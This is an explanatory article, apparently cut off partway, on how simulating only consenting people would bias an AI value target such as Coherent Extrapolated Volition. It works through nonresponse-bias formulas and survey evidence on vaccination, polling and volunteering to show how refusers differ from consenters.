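# Refusal bias: how an AI's values would be skewed if only consenting people were simulated

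## What is refusal bias, and why would an AI's values depend on who consents?

Refusal bias is the difference between the result researchers get only from people who agreed to take part and the result they would get from everyone. Survey and medical researchers have long worried about it under names such as nonresponse error and selection bias. It matters for AI because some proposals would set the goals of a very capable AI by simulating people to work out what they would want after learning more and thinking longer. If the developers simulate only people who consent, the AI's goals will be based only on what those people would want.

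Suppose a project asks a thousand people for permission to simulate them. Six hundred agree (the consenters) and four hundred decline (the refusers), a consent rate of 60%. The project wants to know whether the AI should try to extend human lives far beyond their present length. Of the six hundred simulated people, 420, or 70%, favour this. The project doesn't simulate the refusers, but suppose 160 of them, or 40%, would have favoured it too. Across the whole thousand that makes 580 people, or 58%, so the refusal bias is 12 percentage points. If the coherence threshold, the level of agreement the AI needs before it acts, is two-thirds, the AI will try to extend lives, but it would not have done so if the project had simulated everyone.

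The bias arises because refusers differ from consenters on the question being asked, not simply because many people refused. If 280 of the 400 refusers had also been in favour, the figure for everyone would be 70% and the bias would be zero. The people running the project cannot check whether refusers differ, because they would have to simulate them without permission.

### What the simulations are for

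A value target is the set of values that developers build an AI to serve. It can be a written document, such as Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out objectives for the company's models and was written without simulating anyone. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates the problem of deciding what the target should be from the problem of finding out what people actually want. Refusal bias involves both problems, because it is partly an error in measuring what people want and partly a question of whether the target should include people who refuse to be simulated.

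Extrapolation means working out what a person would want with more knowledge, more reflection and better self-understanding. The best-known proposal for using it is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In one of its examples, a man called Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky describes Fred's "volition" as being for box B, since box A would not give him what he wants. In a harder example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and gives a principled reason. Examining Fred's mind shows that the reason is a cover for hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the killing out of Fred's volition. A later article on Arbital, a website that explains AI alignment, is *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*.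 It lists three ways to extrapolate: knowing more facts, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better, with some gain in self-control.

Yudkowsky had in mind a detailed model of each individual mind, which the AI might base on a complete readout of the person's brain state or on some approximation. The model approximates an experiment no one could run, which would give the person new knowledge, let them think for a year, and see what opinions they hold after fifty more years of growing up. A questionnaire could not supply any of this, though Yudkowsky allows that much cruder guesswork about modern people might predict some parts of the answer.

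Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) then combines the individual results by directing the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. In Yudkowsky's account, coherence rises as more people actively share a wish and hold it more strongly and consistently, and falls as others oppose it. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Preventing a narrow set of outcomes takes less consensus than aiming for one. Where wishes don't cohere, the AI should leave the matter alone. Arbital's example is that nearly everyone would object to an AI turning them into paperclips, while no such agreement exists about pizza toppings.

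Yudkowsky had begun to revise these rules by the end of the same essay. He meant CEV as a starting procedure that humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else. Arbital advises against making CEV the goal of anyone's first advanced AI, on the grounds that it is too complicated to get right on the first attempt.

Weighing by strength makes missing people matter more than they would in a headcount. Suppose a hundred of the thousand people in the opening case object to a plan strongly enough to block it, and eighty of them are also refusers. The project would then simulate only twenty objectors among six hundred people, or about 3%, when the true share is 10%. A minority could lose its veto this way even if the averages on most other questions hardly changed.

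Other criticisms of CEV are broader. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV still defines correctness as what humanity would want, so a developer must solve the whole extrapolation problem before getting any use from the idea. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects that CEV treats even profound disagreements about values as errors to be corrected. This second objection bears directly on refusal. If consenters and refusers differ only because of mistakes, extrapolation would bring them together and the absence of the refusers would matter little, but if they care about fundamentally different things, the gap would remain after any amount of reflection.

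The extrapolation base is the set of people whose values the AI extrapolates and combines. For Yudkowsky, it is "humanity's billions as they exist today". Arbital also includes everyone alive, even young children and tribes that have never heard of AI, mainly because it would be unfair to leave out living people who have no power. No step of the procedure requires anyone's consent. The closest thing is a scenario Yudkowsky imagines in which the AI learns to predict people and then predicts that they would not want a mere machine to predict them, so the attempt fails harmlessly. But that safeguard depends on humanity as a whole and lets no individual opt out, and it operates only after the AI has done the modelling that people might object to.

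### Why a project might ask first

One reason to ask for consent is that the simulations might be people. Arbital's *Mindcrime*, named after a term of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes how an AI trying to make accurate predictions could model a human in so much detail that the model is a person, though not necessarily the same person as the original. The AI might run and discard many such models for each living human. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma, a computer system that mirrors the causal structure of a brain, and list ten ways her makers plausibly wrong her, including making her suffer, deceiving her and deleting her copies. They note that human emulations may be decades away, if they ever arrive. The people copied may also object. *Cognitive Digital Twins* (2026) warns that institutions may treat a simulated public's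 acceptance of a policy as a substitute for consulting the real public, and *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people imitated by today's AI systems cannot see, approve or correct the imitations.

Consent answers the second set of objections better than the first. Emma's makers built her from brain scans of thousands of eager volunteers, but Emma herself never agreed to anything. Volunteers can consent to being copied, but it is much less clear that they can accept suffering on behalf of the resulting mind. A project could try to avoid this problem by using only models that have no experiences. Yudkowsky worried that this requirement "might create systematic biases" of its own, as well as limiting how accurately the AI could predict individuals.

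An AI might be able to predict who would consent instead of asking them. A commenter on the *Mindcrime* article suggests that the AI would need only a primitive grasp of Yudkowsky's views to realize that an idealized Yudkowsky would dislike a literal simulation of himself. Yudkowsky replies that working out which computations people would condemn may require the very models in dispute. The commenter seems right about the crudest cases, since people's stated views on copying minds are not hard to look up. For everyone else, asking is safer, and some of those asked will decline.

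### Who else is missing

A project that simulates only consenters loses other people besides refusers. Survey researchers have standard codes for sorting them, which AAPOR's *Standard Definitions* (2023), a manual from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, sets out in detail. Its categories carry over to simulation fairly well:

| Who is missing | What happened | Nearest survey category |
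|---|---|---|
| Refuser | The project asked, and the person declined | Refusal |
| Person never reached | The invitation did not arrive, or the project had no means of sending one | Non-contact; a coverage problem if the person had no chance of selection |
| Person unable to consent | Infancy, dementia, serious illness, or no shared language | Physically or mentally unable; language barrier |
| Person with an unwilling guardian | A parent or guardian said no | Guardian refusal |
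| Person who dropped out | The person agreed, then withdrew | Break-off |

Only the first row is refusal bias in the strict sense. More invitations might bring in a villager who has no postal address and has expressed no view about simulation, but they would do little to change the mind of someone who has thought about it and said no.

The line between refusal and non-contact is blurry in practice. AAPOR codes a person who makes an appointment and fails to keep it as an implicit refusal, but someone who never picked up the phone as a non-contact. How people are classified can change the reported rate of agreement. Suppose that 150 of the 400 missing people in the opening case had never received the invitation. The project could then report that 60% of the people on its list agreed, or that 71% of those it reached did (600 out of 850). AAPOR warns that it's impossible to tell from a response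 rate alone whether nonresponse has caused error, or how much.

People who cannot consent pose a different problem. CEV includes everyone, so it needs no special arrangement for infants or people with Alzheimer's disease. Yudkowsky uses them to argue for combining wishes across humanity, because an infant's volition, extrapolated in isolation, might not include growing into a human adult. A consent rule must either exclude such people or let someone else decide for them. Under AAPOR's *Code of Ethics* (2026), a parent, guardian or other proxy makes that decision for surveys. If simulation followed the same rule, children's inclusion in the base would depend on their parents' attitudes, so a community of refusers would remove its children's values along with its own.

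Dropping out of a simulation is harder to interpret than dropping out of a survey. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025), which discusses digital recreations of real people, raises the question of whether someone can revoke consent after granting it, and whether a person can truly consent to such a copy. AAPOR groups people who abandon an interview with those who refuse one, which is reasonable for a twenty-minute questionnaire. But a person who withdraws after the project has published its first results may be reacting to those results, which someone who declined at the outset could not have done. The project would also have to decide whether to recompute the target without the person who left.

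### Skewed results and unfair procedures

A skewed result and unfair treatment of the people involved are separate problems, and either can occur without the other. In the opening case, the project might have explained everything clearly, put no pressure on anyone and given all thousand people the same choice, and the figure would still be 70% instead of 58%. Suppose instead that a developer builds simulations of all thousand from medical records and private messages without telling them. If the models are accurate, the developer gets exactly 58%, with no refusal bias, but most people would find the method outrageous.

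Medical research already faces a version of this conflict. Hill, Turner and colleagues (2013) note in *Let's get the best quality research we can* that opt-in consent is known to introduce selection bias into studies of existing health data. They also report that most earlier studies found the public valued opt-in consent, and that people could see research without it as an invasion of privacy.

Giving everyone the chance to consent is a weak excuse for a skewed result, because refusing to be simulated is unlike staying home on election day. Voting takes an hour or so, while having a say in the value target requires letting one's mind be copied, with whatever risk that carries for the copy. A person can object to the copying and still care a great deal about what the AI does, since refusers will live with it like everyone else. If the developers announced that the target was only ever the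 values of consenters, that would remove the bias by definition, but the four hundred refusers would still have no say.

Most people who decline would presumably do so for reasons other than influencing the outcome, such as distrust of the project or a belief that copying a mind is wrong. How far such self-selection would skew a value target is partly an empirical question, and evidence about who refuses surveys and medical studies bears on it. People could also refuse strategically, declining in order to change the result rather than because they object to being simulated. Under the two-thirds rule in the opening case, strategic refusal would have backfired on opponents of life extension, because their absence carried the plan over the threshold. But if the project had also promised to do nothing unless seven hundred of the thousand agreed to take part, the same four hundred refusals would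 have stopped it.

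## When does refusal distort an average, and by how much?

Refusal distorts an average when the people who refuse would have raised or lowered it. The distortion grows with the share of people who refuse and with the gap between their values and the consenters', and simple algebra gives its exact size.

### Two formulas for the same bias

Let m be the refusal rate, C the average among consenters and F the average among refusers. The average for everyone mixes the two groups in proportion to their size: (1 − m) × C + m × F. A project that simulates only consenters gets C instead. Subtracting the true average from C leaves

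bias = m × (C − F)

which is the refusal rate times the difference between consenters and refusers. In the life-extension case, 40% of people refused and the two groups stood at 70% and 40%, so the bias is 0.4 × 30, or 12 percentage points.

Groves and Couper, in *Designing Surveys Acknowledging Nonresponse*, derive this formula for surveys and apply it to spending on clothes. Respondents in their example spend an average of $201 a quarter. If nonrespondents spend $228, losing 5% of the sample makes the estimate wrong by $1.35, and losing 40% makes it wrong by $10.80. If nonrespondents spend $501, the errors are $15 and $120. Losing 5% of the sample can therefore cause a larger error than losing 40%, if the missing people differ enough from the respondents.

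This formula assumes that each person would always consent or always refuse. But somebody who says no to a stranger on the phone might say yes to their own doctor. Groves and Couper describe an alternative in which each person has their own consent propensity, p, the probability that they agree when asked in a given way.

The statistician Jelke Bethlehem published a formula for this case in 1988, and Jabkowski, Kohler and Kołczyńska (2025), in *Against All Odds*, use it as their definition of nonresponse bias. To derive it, let Y be the value that the project wants to average. Each person contributes their Y with probability p. The project should therefore collect values adding up to about the sum of p × Y, from a number of people equal to about the sum of p. Dividing one by the other gives the consenters' average, mean(p × Y) / mean(p). Subtracting the true average, mean(Y), leaves

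bias = [mean(p × Y) − mean(p) × mean(Y)] / mean(p) = cov(p, Y) / mean(p)

The covariance, cov(p, Y), is positive if people with high values of Y tend to be more willing to consent, negative if they tend to be less willing, and zero if willingness and Y have no linear relationship.

Take a value that 40% of people hold. Of those who hold it, 30% consent to simulation, and of those who don't, 60% consent. A thousand people then divide as follows:

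| | Consent | Refuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the value | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Do not hold it | 360 | 240 | 600 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The consent rate is 48%. Only 120 of the 480 consenters hold the value, which is 25%, so the bias is minus 15 points. Both formulas give the same answer:

- **Refusal rate times difference.** Among refusers, 280 of 520 hold the value, or 53.8%. The bias is 0.52 × (25 − 53.8), or −15 points.
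- **Covariance over mean propensity.** The mean of p × Y is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, because people without the value have a Y of zero. The product of the two means is 0.48 × 0.4 = 0.192. The covariance is therefore −0.072, and dividing by 0.48 gives −0.15.

The two formulas agree because, once everyone has decided, each person's p is in effect either 1 or 0. The covariance is then (1 − m) × m × (C − F), and dividing it by the consent rate, 1 − m, gives the first formula.

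For a value that people either hold or don't, the share of consenters who hold it equals the true share times the holders' consent rate divided by the overall consent rate. Here that is 40% × 30/48 = 25%. This shortcut is useful for small minorities. The hundred objectors in the last section consented at 20% when the overall rate was 60%, so their share fell to a third of its true size.

### Why a larger sample does not help

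Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, rewrote the error of an average as the product of three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the data, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ on the value in question. The correlation ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is between a person's value and whether that person is in the data, measured across the whole population. The identity follows from the covariance formula, because a covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable with mean f is √(f × (1 − f)). Dividing that standard deviation by f gives the middle factor.

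In the example, f is 0.48, so the middle factor is √(0.52/0.48), or 1.04. The standard deviation of a value held by 40% of people is √(0.4 × 0.6), or 0.49. An error of −0.15 therefore implies a correlation of −0.15 / (1.04 × 0.49), or about −0.29. That is a moderate correlation by the usual conventions of social science, and it was enough to lower the value's apparent share from 40% to 25%.

The number of people in the data, n, enters the identity only through f. If the project asks a million people instead of a thousand and they consent at the same rates, f is still 48% and the error is still 15 points. But the usual margin of error shrinks from about 4 points either way with 480 consenters to about a tenth of a point with 480,000. Both intervals centre on 25% and miss the true figure of 40%, but the narrower one looks far more trustworthy. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

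We can express the damage as an equivalent sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen people who would produce an average with the same typical error if they all took part. In the example, that number is about eleven, whether the project simulates 480 people or 480 million.

Much weaker correlations also distort averages. Meng considers a data set that covers half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, with a correlation of 0.05 between a person's answer and being in the data. It estimates an average no more accurately than 400 randomly chosen respondents would. By the same formula, a data set covering 80% of any large population at that correlation is equivalent to at most 1,600 random respondents. Using data from a large survey about the 2016 presidential election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it.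 At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, are about as informative as 400 random ones.

Correlations this small can accompany large errors, because they partly reflect how few people are in the data. Suppose the project picks a thousand people at random from a population of a million and 480 consent. Then f is 0.048%, and the correlation across the whole million shrinks to about −0.007. But the middle factor rises from 1.04 to about 46, so the expected error is still 15 points.

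Meng also derives what he calls the law of large populations. If the share included and the correlation stay fixed, the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample of the same size, grows with the square root of the population size. In the example, the result is about 9 standard errors off for a population of a thousand and would be about 26,000 off for eight billion. The error in points is the same in both cases, but a global project's ordinary statistics would understate it far more.

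The correlation is the factor a project most needs to know, but the project can't calculate it from its own data. Everyone in the data consented, so consent doesn't vary and can't be correlated with anything. Meng could calculate the correlation for the election because officials later counted the votes, but a simulation project would have no such count.

The identity is exact whatever the reason people are missing, but it assumes that the recorded values are right. A simulation that misrepresents the person it copies introduces its own error, which may add to refusal bias or happen to offset it.

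### The American vaccine surveys

Survey researchers rarely learn the true answer to a question they ask, and COVID-19 vaccination was an exception. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled counts of first doses from state and local offices. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared three online surveys of American adults with those counts:

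| Survey | Typical size | How it found people | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | Invitations to active Facebook users | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Texts and emails to households with known contact details | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | A standing panel recruited by post, with tablets for people who lacked internet access | 4.2 points |

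The smallest survey came closest to the CDC figure, which fell within its 95% confidence intervals in 10 of 11 waves. The intervals for Delphi-Facebook were too narrow to see on a chart and far from the CDC figure. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 a week of Delphi-Facebook data estimated the national vaccination rate only as accurately as a random sample of fewer than ten people would.

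Education is part of the explanation. People without a four-year degree were less likely to have had the vaccine, and in late March the Delphi-Facebook sample underrepresented them by nearly 20 points even after its designers adjusted it for age and gender. But the Census Bureau adjusted its own survey for education and race and still greatly overestimated vaccination. Bradley and colleagues also took one wave of the Axios-Ipsos data and adjusted it using only age and gender, much as Delphi-Facebook did. The result overestimated vaccination by 2 points, compared with 11 for Delphi-Facebook at the time. Most of Axios-Ipsos's advantage therefore came from how Ipsos recruited its panel, rather than how it adjusted the data.

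Refusal isn't the only cause of these errors. Some Americans don't use Facebook, and the Census Bureau had a phone number or email address for only about 81% of the households on its list, so many people never had the chance to refuse. Two of three other small or medium-sized surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC figure, so being small didn't guarantee accuracy either. The comparison is good evidence that a larger size doesn't correct a skewed sample, but it doesn't show how much of the skew came from refusal.

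*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* later found a similar pattern in India. A Facebook-based survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated first-dose vaccination by 37% on average between May and September 2021. A designed survey with 2,700 respondents was off by 14%.

The people who ran Delphi-Facebook accept that it overestimated vaccination but dispute that it was nearly worthless. In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) reply that they designed it to spot local changes quickly, which a steady bias does not prevent. By early May its ranking of the states by vaccination rate agreed well with the CDC's (rank correlation 0.8). They estimate that a perfectly random survey would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states equally well that summer. They also object that vaccination status was self-reported, and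 that Meng's correlation is hard to interpret when some answers are wrong.

Reinhart and Tibshirani are right that a sample can be useless for one purpose and good for another. But their defence covers only comparisons between groups or dates with about the same bias. Here the overestimate grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the speed of the vaccination campaign as well as its extent. According to Groves and Couper, a comparison between two groups is accurate if both refuse at the same rate and consenters differ from refusers by the same amount in each.

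A project that only compares which of two countries cares more about some value might meet that condition. A coherence threshold is a harder case because it depends on the level of agreement, and the estimate of that level can be wrong even when every ranking is correct.

### Ignorable and non-ignorable refusal

A project's ability to correct for the people it lacks depends on whether and why refusal is related to the value being measured. If the two are unrelated, as when people decline because they are moving house or have a cold, the refusers resemble the consenters and the only loss is a smaller sample. Si, Little and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Nonresponse Bias Analysis in Educational Assessment Surveys*, describe the assumption that they are unrelated as strong and unrealistic for most surveys.

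More often, something else influences both whether people hold the value and whether they consent. Say the thousand people in the example are 500 villagers and 500 city dwellers. Of the villagers, 70% hold the value and 24% consent. Of the city dwellers, 10% hold it and 72% consent. Within each group, holders are as willing to consent as everyone else. So 120 villagers consent, 84 of them holders, and 360 city dwellers consent, 36 of them holders. That makes 120 holders among 480 consenters, the same misleading 25% as before. But the rates among consenters within each group, 70% and 10%, are correct, and a project that knows half the population lives in villages can average them and recover 40%. Refusal of this kind is ignorable because it no longer depends on the value once the project takes the known characteristics into account.

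The term is a little misleading, because the raw result is still wrong by 15 points. The project can safely ignore the reason for refusing, but only after it has made the adjustment.

Refusal is non-ignorable when it still depends on the value after the project has taken all known characteristics into account. This happens most directly when the value itself makes people refuse. Someone who thinks that minds should stay private will tend to decline a request to copy theirs, wherever they live. Suppose 40% of villagers and 40% of city dwellers hold this value, and in both groups 30% of holders consent, compared with 60% of others. Holders then make up only 25% of the consenters in each group, so any reweighting of the two groups still gives 25% instead of 40%.

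A hidden common cause has the same effect. Distrust of technology companies, for example, might lead people both to refuse and to want strict limits on what an AI may do. The refusal is non-ignorable if the project has no measure of distrust for the refusers, but it might become ignorable if the project has a good measure for everyone it asked. So whether refusal is ignorable depends partly on what the project knows, as well as on what people are like.

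The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) includes an American example of each kind. In a 2005 survey on adult education, women responded more readily than men, and weighting the two sexes by their shares of the population solved the problem. Surveys of volunteering are much harder to fix, because people who volunteer are also more willing to answer surveys, both within and between demographic groups. The usual adjustments therefore leave volunteers overrepresented.

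The consenters' data alone can't show which kind of refusal a project faces. In the first village example, 70% of consenting villagers hold the value. If 90% of the 380 villagers who refused also held it, instead of 70%, the project's records would be the same, and the true figure for everyone would be nearly 48%. Si and colleagues add that an adjustment reduces bias only if the known characteristics predict both who responds and how people would answer. If an adjustment based on weak predictors barely changes the result, that is little reason to think the bias is small.

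For a value target, non-ignorable refusal seems most likely on questions close to the request itself, such as whether copying a mind is wrong, how far to trust AI developers, or how much privacy matters. Age and region would probably explain some of the differences, but probably not all. On many other questions, including Arbital's pizza toppings, there is no obvious reason for people who hold one view to refuse more than people who hold another.

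### Why the refusal rate is a poor guide

A project would know its refusal rate exactly, and it would be tempting to treat a low one as proof of a sound result. The rate does set a limit. If 5% of people refuse, the share of people holding some value cannot be off by more than 5 points, and if 52% refuse it could in principle be off by 52. Below that limit the rate reveals little. The table varies the consent rates from the example while 40% of people still hold the value:

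| Holders who consent | Others who consent | Overall consent rate | Share of consenters who hold the value | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 48% | 25% | −15 points |
| 15% | 30% | 24% | 25% | −15 points |
| 30% | 80% | 60% | 20% | −20 points |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 0 |

Halving everyone's willingness to consent leaves the bias unchanged, because the covariance and the mean propensity both halve. Raising the consent rate from 48% to 60% can remove the bias or make it worse, depending on who the extra consenters are. Making it worse is a practical danger, because the easiest way to raise the rate is to recruit the people who are already closest to agreeing. The National Research Council warns that survey managers trying to raise a response rate may do this.

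In *Nonresponse Rates and Nonresponse Bias in Household Surveys* (2006), Robert Groves pooled the results of earlier studies and found that the nonresponse rate was a poor indicator of how large the bias was. In a 2008 paper, Groves and Emilia Peytcheva analyzed 59 studies and found very little correlation between the two.

A survey has a single response rate, but the resulting bias can differ from question to question. Pew Research Center found that the same low response rates produced large errors on volunteering but not on party allegiance or religious affiliation. Its phone polls overstated the share of adults who had taken part in a sports or recreation organisation by about 16 percentage points. A simulation project would also have one consent rate and thousands of values to average, so finding little bias in one average would be weak evidence that the others were accurate.

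Some researchers doubt that the evidence shows response rates hardly matter. In *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias*, Brick and Tourangeau (2017) re-examined the 2008 data and found important differences between whole studies as well as between the questions within each study. They also argue from theory that higher response rates can reduce the average bias across a study's estimates, even if they don't improve every one. In 2018, Carina Cornesse and Michael Bosnjak analyzed 69 papers and found that higher response rates went with less bias.

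Any such collection is also limited because researchers can measure the bias only where they know something about the people who did not respond, from official records, an earlier interview or a follow-up. These sources cover facts such as health and employment better than people's deepest values. Researchers can also compare an ordinary survey with a more persistent one. In one Pew experiment that the National Research Council describes, a five-day survey reached a response rate of 25% and a longer, more rigorous one reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons. This suggests that including the people whom extra effort brings in changes the results little, but the comparison includes no answers from the half who did not respond even to the longer survey.

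In the most recent large study, Jabkowski and colleagues examined 776 European surveys from 1999 to 2020. Response rates fell by 7 or 8 percentage points a decade, but the bias did not rise. To measure bias without outside records, they looked at married respondents in two-person households and checked how far the share of women departed from the expected figure of about half. Between a fifth and a quarter of the surveys departed by more than chance would normally allow, but those with low response rates were no worse than the others. Jabkowski and colleagues caution that these were high-quality surveys with moderate response rates, and that their measure covers only sex. Few people would refuse a survey because of their sex, but some would refuse to be simulated because of the values the project wants to measure.

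## How do people who refuse surveys differ in values and attitudes?

People who refuse surveys tend to volunteer less and be less involved in politics than people who answer them. The two groups differ less in party loyalty, and the direction of that difference has changed over the years. Researchers have mostly found little difference in generosity or in how extreme people's opinions are.

Refusers don't answer questions about their values, so all the evidence on how they differ is indirect. Some researchers look refusers up in records such as voter registers. Others go back to them with a much shorter questionnaire. Others use panels, which question the same people repeatedly, and examine the earlier answers of people who later dropped out. But records contain little about values, many refusers turn down the short questionnaire too, and everyone who drops out of a panel had agreed to join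 it.

### Volunteering

The best-documented difference is in volunteer work. In 2009, Katharine Abraham, Sara Helms and Stanley Presser studied it using two linked American government surveys. The American Time Use Survey draws its sample from people who have already answered the Current Population Survey, which had asked about volunteering. The researchers therefore knew how much volunteering people had reported, even if those people ignored the second survey. Volunteers were more likely to answer the Time Use Survey.

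According to the National Research Council, estimates of volunteering varied greatly from one American survey to another, and they had not fallen over time as other measures of community life had. Volunteers' greater willingness to answer surveys helps to explain both patterns, because falling response rates can then hide a real decline in volunteering. Suppose 30% of people volunteer and are 1.2 times as likely to answer as everyone else. A survey will find that 34% volunteer. If the true figure drops to 25% while volunteers become 1.5 times as likely to answer, the survey will find 33%, hiding almost all of the decline.

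The pattern also appears outside the United States. *Getting it Right* (2018) found that dropout from a Danish panel led to overestimates of the share of people who volunteer.

Both studies probably miss part of the gap, because they leave out people who refused the first survey. But volunteering is only a rough guide to what people value. A parent with two jobs may have no time for a survey or a food bank and still care a great deal about hungry people. The gap in concern for others could therefore be much smaller than the gap in volunteering. Abraham and her colleagues also found that refusal made the estimated total too high but generally did not distort conclusions about which kinds of people volunteer.

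### Party loyalty

American polls overstated Joe Biden's lead over Donald Trump in 2020, and many people suspected that Trump's supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. Clinton, Lapinski and Trussler (2022), in *Reluctant Republicans?*, tested this with pre-election phone polls in 12 states. The pollsters took names from voter registers, so they knew the likely party even of people who hung up. Among people the interviewers reached, Democrats were 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate than Republicans and 6 points more likely than independents. These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for age, gender, race, local support for Trump and the effects of COVID-19.

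A 3-point gap in participation rates biases a sample more when few people take part. In a state with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, if 53% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans take part, the sample shows a false Democratic lead of 3 points. If the rates are 13% and 10%, the false lead is 13 points.

When Clinton and his colleagues adjusted the polls to correct for unequal cooperation between the two parties' supporters, the average error in the winning margin fell by 4 points. Large errors remained in some swing states, including Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. One possible reason is that Republicans who talk to pollsters differ from those who don't, so counting the right number of Republicans would not fully correct the polls.

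The registers are also often wrong about party. Clinton explained why in a podcast interview with the Niskanen Center, an American think tank. Some states record the party that voters choose when they register, but elsewhere companies have to infer it, for example from the primaries people voted in or from how their neighbourhood votes. In a state that one party dominates, such as Tennessee, supporters of the other party may vote in the dominant party's primaries because those are the contests that matter. Clinton also said that the data can't show whether Republicans were unusually reluctant to answer or Democrats unusually eager, and that the pandemic may have affected who answered.

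Republicans are sometimes more likely than Democrats to respond, as Pew Research Center found in a 2018 test that also used voter records. In Pew's own panel, 22% of Trump's 2016 voters had stopped taking part by 2020, compared with 19% of people who had voted for Hillary Clinton or a third party. The two groups' demographics essentially explained this difference, so ordinary weighting could have corrected it, unlike the partisan gap in the 2020 phone polls.

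The 2024 polls were more accurate than those in 2020, but they overstated Democratic support for the third presidential election running. AAPOR's *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025) reviewed 611 polls from the last two weeks of the campaign. On average they overstated the Democratic margin by 2.7 points, down from 4.6 points in 2020. Moving one voter from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so this is an error of about 1.4 points in a candidate's share of the vote. In the midterm elections of 2018 and 2022, when Trump was not on the ballot, the average error in either direction was under a point.

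These errors are in the published figures, which pollsters had already adjusted. By 2024 many pollsters were using people's past votes to adjust their samples, so the raw samples may have been further off than the published results. Refusal was not the only cause of the errors, since AAPOR attributes a moderate share to turnout, which rose in counties that had backed Trump in 2020 and fell in those that had backed Biden. Polls also overstated Democratic support among Hispanic voters.

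The task force found that in Republican-leaning areas, the polls had too few Republicans relative to the Democrats there. Correcting only for where people live would have missed this. The finding resembles non-ignorable refusal, the kind that still biases results after adjustment for known characteristics.

### Are refusers more moderate?

A project with a coherence threshold also needs to know how much people disagree. If moderates refuse more often than people with strong views, consenters will seem more divided than the public is, and the AI will fail to act on some matters where it should.

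Amnon Cavari and Guy Freedman argued in 2023 that refusal has exaggerated American political divisions in this way. They had no direct information about refusers' opinions, so they measured how far apart Democrats and Republicans stood on 1,223 policy questions from 158 Pew surveys conducted between 2004 and 2018. On the economy, energy and immigration, the parties were further apart in surveys with lower cooperation. On foreign policy they were closer together in those surveys, and on civil rights and welfare the gap was unrelated to cooperation.

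In the same Niskanen Center podcast, Cavari attributes this to the people who agree to be interviewed being more educated and more interested in politics. On most domestic issues, such people know their party's position and tend to share it. On foreign policy, he suggests, they pay more attention to non-partisan experts, while less engaged people follow their party.

Cooperation fell steadily over those years while the parties moved apart, so it's hard to tell whether one trend caused the other. Cavari and Freedman tried to separate them with ridge regression, a statistical method that penalizes large effects. *Regularized Regression Can Reintroduce Backdoor Confounding* (Mellon and Prosser, 2024) shows that the penalty was so strong that it suppressed the estimated effect of time, and part of the general trend then appeared as an effect of falling cooperation.

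Such a penalty implies an assumption about how large effects are likely to be. Mellon and Prosser checked this assumption against 249 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study, by measuring how strongly the average answers had changed over time. Judging by those questions, the probability that time has an effect of at least 0.5 on a standardized scale is about 45%. Even the weakest penalty that Cavari and Freedman used implied a probability of about 3 in 100 quadrillion. When Mellon and Prosser reanalyzed the data with other methods, they found no clear effect of cooperation in either direction.

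This criticism seems right, and it leaves the claim about polarization unproven. But it doesn't show that refusers are as divided as everyone else, because a series of surveys in which everything changes together can't settle the question.

A study of panel dropouts is more direct. The American National Election Studies interview people before a presidential election and again afterwards. Thornton and Dejesus Lina (2026), in *The Politics of Survey Participation*, used the first interviews to compare those who returned for the second with those who didn't, between 1980 and 2016:

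| Answer in the first interview | Returned | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Interest in the campaign (1 to 3) | 2.20 | 2.06 |
| Did not intend to vote | 23% | 30% |
| Extremity on five policy issues (0 to 3) | 1.43 | 1.52 |
| Gap between ratings of the two parties (0 to 100) | 33.8 | 32.9 |

The dropouts were less interested in politics but no more moderate in their opinions, and on policy they were very slightly more extreme. In two longer panels, which returned to people after four years, interest also predicted staying, but extremity did not. Thornton and Dejesus Lina point out that their study can't show who refused the first interview. People who won't discuss politics with a stranger at all may differ from people who give one interview and then move house.

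### Trust, immigration and broader values in Europe

The European Social Survey, which covers attitudes in about two dozen countries, has tried to question people who refuse to take part. In an early attempt, *Estimation of Nonresponse Bias in the European Social Survey* (Billiet and colleagues, 2007) compared respondents who cooperated readily with reluctant ones who had changed their minds, and found significant differences. But people who agree at a second visit may not be like those who always refuse.

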